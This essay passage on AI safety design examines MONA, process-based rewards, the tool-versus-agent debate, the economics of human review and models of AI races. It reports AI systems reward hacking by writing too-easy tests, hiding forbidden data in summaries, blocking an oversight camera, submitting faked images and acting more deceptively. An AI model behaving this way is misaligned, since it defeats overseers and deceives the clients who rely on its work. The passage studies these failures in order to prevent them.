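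Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks for language models, each with two steps, and on longer tasks in grid worlds. In one language task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application and then used the summary to decide on the loan. With ordinary training, it learned to hide forbidden information in the summary. In the grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes.

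MONA prevented these strategies. The agents lost the extra reward from cheating but kept the performance the designers wanted, and on the programming task they did better by that measure. This is good evidence that a short horizon can remove a specific kind of failure with little loss of performance. The experiments don't measure how much performance is lost on tasks where the best plan would surprise the overseer, and two-step tasks leave little room for long plans of any kind.

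A developer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over a few steps. *MONA* describes this as adjusting how much of an agent's foresight comes from optimisation and how much from approval. With a five-step horizon, the grid robot would need the overseer's help only for the eight actions up to unlocking the door. It could find shortcuts of up to five moves by itself, including the gap, but it could also find ways of cheating that take up to five moves.

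Giving the overseer a better forecasting tool, such as an accurate simulator, doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer used it to see where each action led and then scored the result, the agent could again earn approval for plans that nobody understood. Approval has to come from consequences that the overseer can foresee and understand, so the method excludes both helpful and harmful strategies that are beyond the overseer's understanding.

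### Rewarding steps or answers

*Process-based* training applies a related idea to written reasoning by rewarding each step that a judge considers sound, whereas *outcome-based* training rewards a solution if its final answer is correct. Process-based training imposes a short horizon only if each step's score affects that step alone, as in MONA. If the developer instead adds up the scores for all the steps and uses ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can still learn to write an early step that makes later steps score well.

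*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, compared the two approaches on primary-school mathematics problems. Both led to about the same share of correct final answers, and outcome-based training needed fewer human labels. Sound reasoning also required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.4 per cent had faulty reasoning under the team's best methods, compared with 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work.

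Process feedback looked better on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each competition-style problem. The model trained on judgements of steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model trained on final answers. The study compared ways to select solutions, so it doesn't show that a language model trained on step scores would reason better.

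Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution, whereas a program can check a numerical answer with almost no work. The step judgements contain more information, because a wrong answer at the end of a ten-step solution doesn't show which step was at fault.

Outcome rewards have since become a common part of training reasoning models. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model could exploit a learned judge. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, the main drawback of process-based training therefore seems to be the difficulty of obtaining a reliable judge. Where no program can check the result, outcome-based training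 also needs a fallible judge, so its advantage is smaller.

Developers can reduce the human work by automating the judgements. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues scored each step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and counting the correct answers. This needs no human labels, but the score now depends on outcomes, which brings back the long horizon much as giving MONA's overseer a simulator does.

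### Who plans instead

The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Who or what plans instead | Measured cost | Cost that people have only argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | The surrounding program or its users | None published | Slower discovery, more refusals, delayed learning |
| MONA | The overseer, during training | Loss of reward from cheating, in small tests | Loss of good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
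| Process-based training | Whoever judges the steps | More labels, with similar final accuracy on easy mathematics | Loss of sound methods that the judge doesn't recognise |

The program surrounding the Scientist AI has to plan again at every decision, so the total computation grows with use. MONA needs its overseer only during training. The finished agent then acts on foresight it learned from the overseer, much as a chess network can learn from the results of an engine's searches. This takes less computation per decision, but the agent has no overseer to consult in situations that the approvals didn't cover.

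People can't provide all of this foresight directly. If an overseer spent 30 seconds on each action, 10,000 training runs of 1,000 actions each would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. A developer would have to train a model on a sample of the approvals and use it to score the rest. That model would need to predict where actions lead well enough to guide the agent, so training it would take much of the effort saved by not teaching the agent to plan. The agent could also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, although under MONA it could do so only one step at a time.

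## Does the cost push developers towards goal-directed systems?

When people do a system's planning, someone has to pay for their time, and a competitor whose system plans and acts by itself may offer a faster or cheaper service. Safety researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether this competition would make restricted systems commercially unstable.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would work best. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers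 several routes, scores each one and displays the best. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI.

Karnofsky's tool AI does make plans, and the dispute was about who acts on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, called such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

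Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them. To the objection that a tool must act to gather data, he answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. Removing approvals one at a time in this way could turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

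The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents have two advantages. They are worth more to customers, who want a task done and not just advice on how to do it. They also learn better, because they can choose what to compute and which data to collect. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so its movements provide hardly any successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve it.

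The argument about learning uses a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts as actions a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on and a training program's choice of examples. Ordinary language models choose which parts of their input to focus on even when they answer in a single pass. A developer can get nearly all of these benefits in a product that only gives advice. The robot arm needs trials in the world, but they can take place during training.

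### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it matches the tool where actions don't help and can outperform it where they do.

Extra actions can't make the best possible agent worse, because it can ignore any that don't help. But a developer has to use the agent that training produces, and that agent must learn which actions to ignore. In the small finite environments that theorists study, the experience needed to guarantee good performance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Suppose a tool chooses among five answers, and an agent has the same five plus 45 ways of acting on the world. The agent may need ten times as much experience to do equally well, even if none of the 45 ever helps. A trading program that has to learn when not to trade could lose a lot of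 money while it learns.

Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for its exploration to be worthwhile. The proof doesn't show when an agent meets these conditions. The same reasoning would suggest that search can't make an agent worse, but adding it to MR.Q lowered performance on most tasks.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives an argument that doesn't depend on competition. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan can use the tool itself as a resource, so the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create something that keeps going. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan to build an agent. The user would have to approve the plan, so the danger depends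 on how well the user understands it.

### Services and forklifts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to treating advanced AI as a single rational agent. He expected general capability to come from many services that each do a bounded task, including services that develop new ones. Gwern quotes an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a modern economy has too many tasks, changing too quickly, for special-purpose software to cover. Automated development of new services would weaken that objection. Developers have concentrated on general models, as Bostrom's argument would suggest, but customers often use them for bounded jobs, which is closer to what Drexler expected.

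According to the computer scientist Boaz Barak, about 99.9 per cent of the computation used to train a model like GPT-3.5 went into predicting text, and a small amount of further training turned the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. He accepted that people would build useful agents, but argued that their intelligence would come mainly from a predictor without goals, because no system could take trillions of training steps by acting and waiting for rewards.

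Barak's figure describes a period before reinforcement learning became a standard stage in training reasoning models. If prediction takes 99.9 per cent of the computation, converting the predictor into an agent adds only about 0.1 per cent, which is unlikely to deter developers.

### Planning, autonomy and lasting goals

Competition could reward the ability to plan, acting without approval, or having lasting goals, and the debate often treats these as the same thing. Google Maps plans, but it doesn't act without approval or have lasting goals. The grid robot with a lookup table acts without approval, but it doesn't plan or have lasting goals. A coding agent can plan and act without approval but have no lasting goals, so that it stops when the job is finished.

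The losses measured in chess, control and reasoning give developers a reason to build systems that plan. A tool that plans on request avoids those losses, although it still has to wait for a person. So even very large losses from not planning don't by themselves justify removing human approval or giving a system goals that continue after its task ends.

Demand for systems with lasting goals seems weakest among users. Someone who orders a website wants the agent to finish it and has little use for one that keeps pursuing a goal afterwards. The company providing a system may still gain from a longer horizon, even if no user asked for one. Gwern cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to consider the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the largest improvement from a single launch in two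 years.

### From a cost to a price

How strongly a cost pushes developers depends on how much it changes the price of the product. If computation makes up a fraction f of the total cost, and a restriction multiplies the computation by m, the total rises by

f × (m − 1).

Suppose a product costs 100 dollars to provide, including 10 dollars for computation. Running a second full-size model as a monitor would double the computation and raise the total cost by 10 per cent. Multiplying the computation by 30 would raise the total cost by 290 per cent. For a company that sells access to a model and spends half its budget on computation, the same changes would raise the total cost by 50 and 1,450 per cent.

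A hospital might pay 10 per cent more for a system that its insurer trusts, but few buyers would pay almost four times as much unless the law ruled out the alternative. If the amount of experience the restricted system needs doubles with every step of a long task, it can't do the task, and no discount or subsidy would change that. The developer then has to give up either the task or the restriction.

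The formula can also favour systems that don't search. Leela's search takes about 27 times as long per move as its policy alone, so a company that needs only decent chess moves would save money by leaving search out.

### Waiting for a person

Approval takes time, and a rule from computer engineering called *Amdahl's law* describes the effect. If a machine handles a fraction p of a process and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

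1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

However large k gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p). In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so better software can never make the system more than twice as fast.

The law also implies that the incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work that a machine can do and one hour of human review.

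| Speed of the machine's part | Hours with review | Hours without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 | 0.09 | 12 times |

A developer can get most of this saving without eliminating review. In the middle row, reviewing only the riskiest tenth of jobs brings the average down to one hour, compared with 0.9 hours for no review. This works only if somebody can tell which jobs are risky.

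Human input may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", where players compete with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players contributed by choosing among the engine's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

### More code, fewer releases

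*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured a human bottleneck in software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 per cent with agents that work unsupervised. Projects increased by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

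People still review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, a standard formula with this elasticity gives

output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is the AI's contribution, h is the human effort, and both start at 1. Raising a to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, raises output by 24 per cent. Making a infinite raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why much better coding agents might add little while human effort stays the same.

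These results give a company a reason to automate review as well. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, cited by IT Brew, 85 per cent agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck away from writing code. But the extra benefit of letting AI work unsupervised has been modest so far. When the increase in commits goes from 140 to 180 per cent, that is only about 17 per cent more commits, and most of the total gain came from tools that a developer was watching. Some of the bottleneck also lies with customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied but no rise in the total use of new apps, and removing reviewers wouldn't make customers use them more.

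The data may understate what agents will eventually do. Quartz (2026) points out that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and that code can take weeks or months to reach users. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

### What companies sell and what they hold back

Developers want to sell agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google also promoted agents at their 2025 conferences.

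Agents have improved quickly at doing whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise up to July came from having a second agent play a demanding client and send work back for correction, and from letting the top model spend up to 150 dollars per project.

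Suppose a client needs one hour to check an agent's work on a project and has to pay for 11.5 hours of human work if the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying the agent first takes 12.2 hours of human time on average, more than the 11.5 hours needed without it. At 16.1 per cent it takes 10.6 hours, and at 41.3 per cent it takes 7.8. Agents start to save human time once the success rate passes about 9 per cent, so steady improvement can change demand fairly suddenly.

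People still have to do the checking. 新智元 reports that automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, the model submitted fake images of a 3D design, and only a judge who opened the design file could tell they were fake. The index also doesn't test professionals who use planning tools, so it can't show whether clients would do better with an agent or a well-equipped freelancer.

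Results from ordinary office work are less favourable to full autonomy. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly. The best two met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee.

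Companies have also accepted some losses to keep control of their models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. That month, the Journal also described a draft code of conduct in which Microsoft ranks human control of its models above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

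These decisions are hard to explain if companies simply choose whatever performs best. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost some time without abandoning agents. Microsoft had given up little, because it had not yet used its draft code in training. Both companies were limiting what a model may do without permission, not trying to build a model that can't plan.

### When a small advantage decides a race

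Several economists and safety researchers have used mathematical models to study when rivals drop precautions. The oldest model discussed here is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A restriction on planning or autonomy is one kind of precaution, and in this model dropping all precautions, from s = 1 to s = 0, helps a team in the race as much as one extra unit of capability.

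Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can add safety only as long as overtaking it remains not worthwhile for a rival, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead. When e = 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the leader take every precaution.

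In this model, the chance of disaster depends heavily on how much capability teams lose by taking precautions. For two teams with e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent when μ is 1 and about 10 per cent when μ is 10. Raising μ tenfold has the same effect as cutting the capability lost to precautions to a tenth. Research that makes restricted systems more efficient could therefore reduce the danger even if nobody changes the rules of the race.

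A small advantage can still be decisive if the winner takes everything. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who can work s times as fast by ignoring safety, but then lose everything with probability p. (Here s is a speed, not a safety level.) In a short race, two safe developers can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones can each expect s(1 − p)/2, because they finish sooner but may fail. Both are better off safe if

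p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer who faces a safe one expects the whole prize, s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. If developers tend to copy whatever earns more against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, safety spreads only when 1/2 exceeds s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The prize matters far more than the size of the speed advantage. With a 50 per cent advantage (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent, and between them developers drift away from safety even though everyone would gain from it. With an advantage of only 5 per cent (s = 1.05), the thresholds are about 5 and 68 per cent, so the upper one falls by only about 10 percentage points.

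A small experiment with human players also suggests this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind in the race. The game was short and simple, and the finding came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered.

### Rules, liability and restraint

A fine can cancel an advantage if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, is at least as large as what the developer saves. If inspectors catch one violation in five, a fine of 50 dollars offsets a saving of 10 dollars, but offsetting a saving of 290 dollars takes a fine of 1,450. The penalty also has to apply to the prize when the prize is most of what the developer stands to gain. In the model of Han and colleagues, a developer caught ignoring safety loses one round's income. That loss hardly matters in a short race for a huge prize, but in a long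 race, where regular income matters more, a high enough chance of being caught makes unsafe development rare.

The threat of a shared disaster may not deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a developer who waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. The developer faces the same possible disaster whether it deploys or waits, so only the prize affects its decision. Liability changes that decision because only the developer who deploys has to pay. Tan calculates that liability removes the incentive to deploy recklessly when it reaches twice the loss to each player, which is the total harm in a two-player race. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser also works. Tan expects liability to deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because a developer can't know beforehand how bad a failure would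 be.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms watch each other and adjust their speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Suppose that fraction is one half, and profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms do better by holding back if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year. A firm may still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

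In this model, a firm that slows down reduces the danger because its rival also has a reason to stop after catching up. The developer in Tan's model can't expect that. Which model fits better depends on whether companies expect restraint from each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rival companies soon supported him. But a company can easily support a slowdown in public and continue development in private.

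The models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more precautions when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. AI companies can react, but mostly to systems their rivals have already released.
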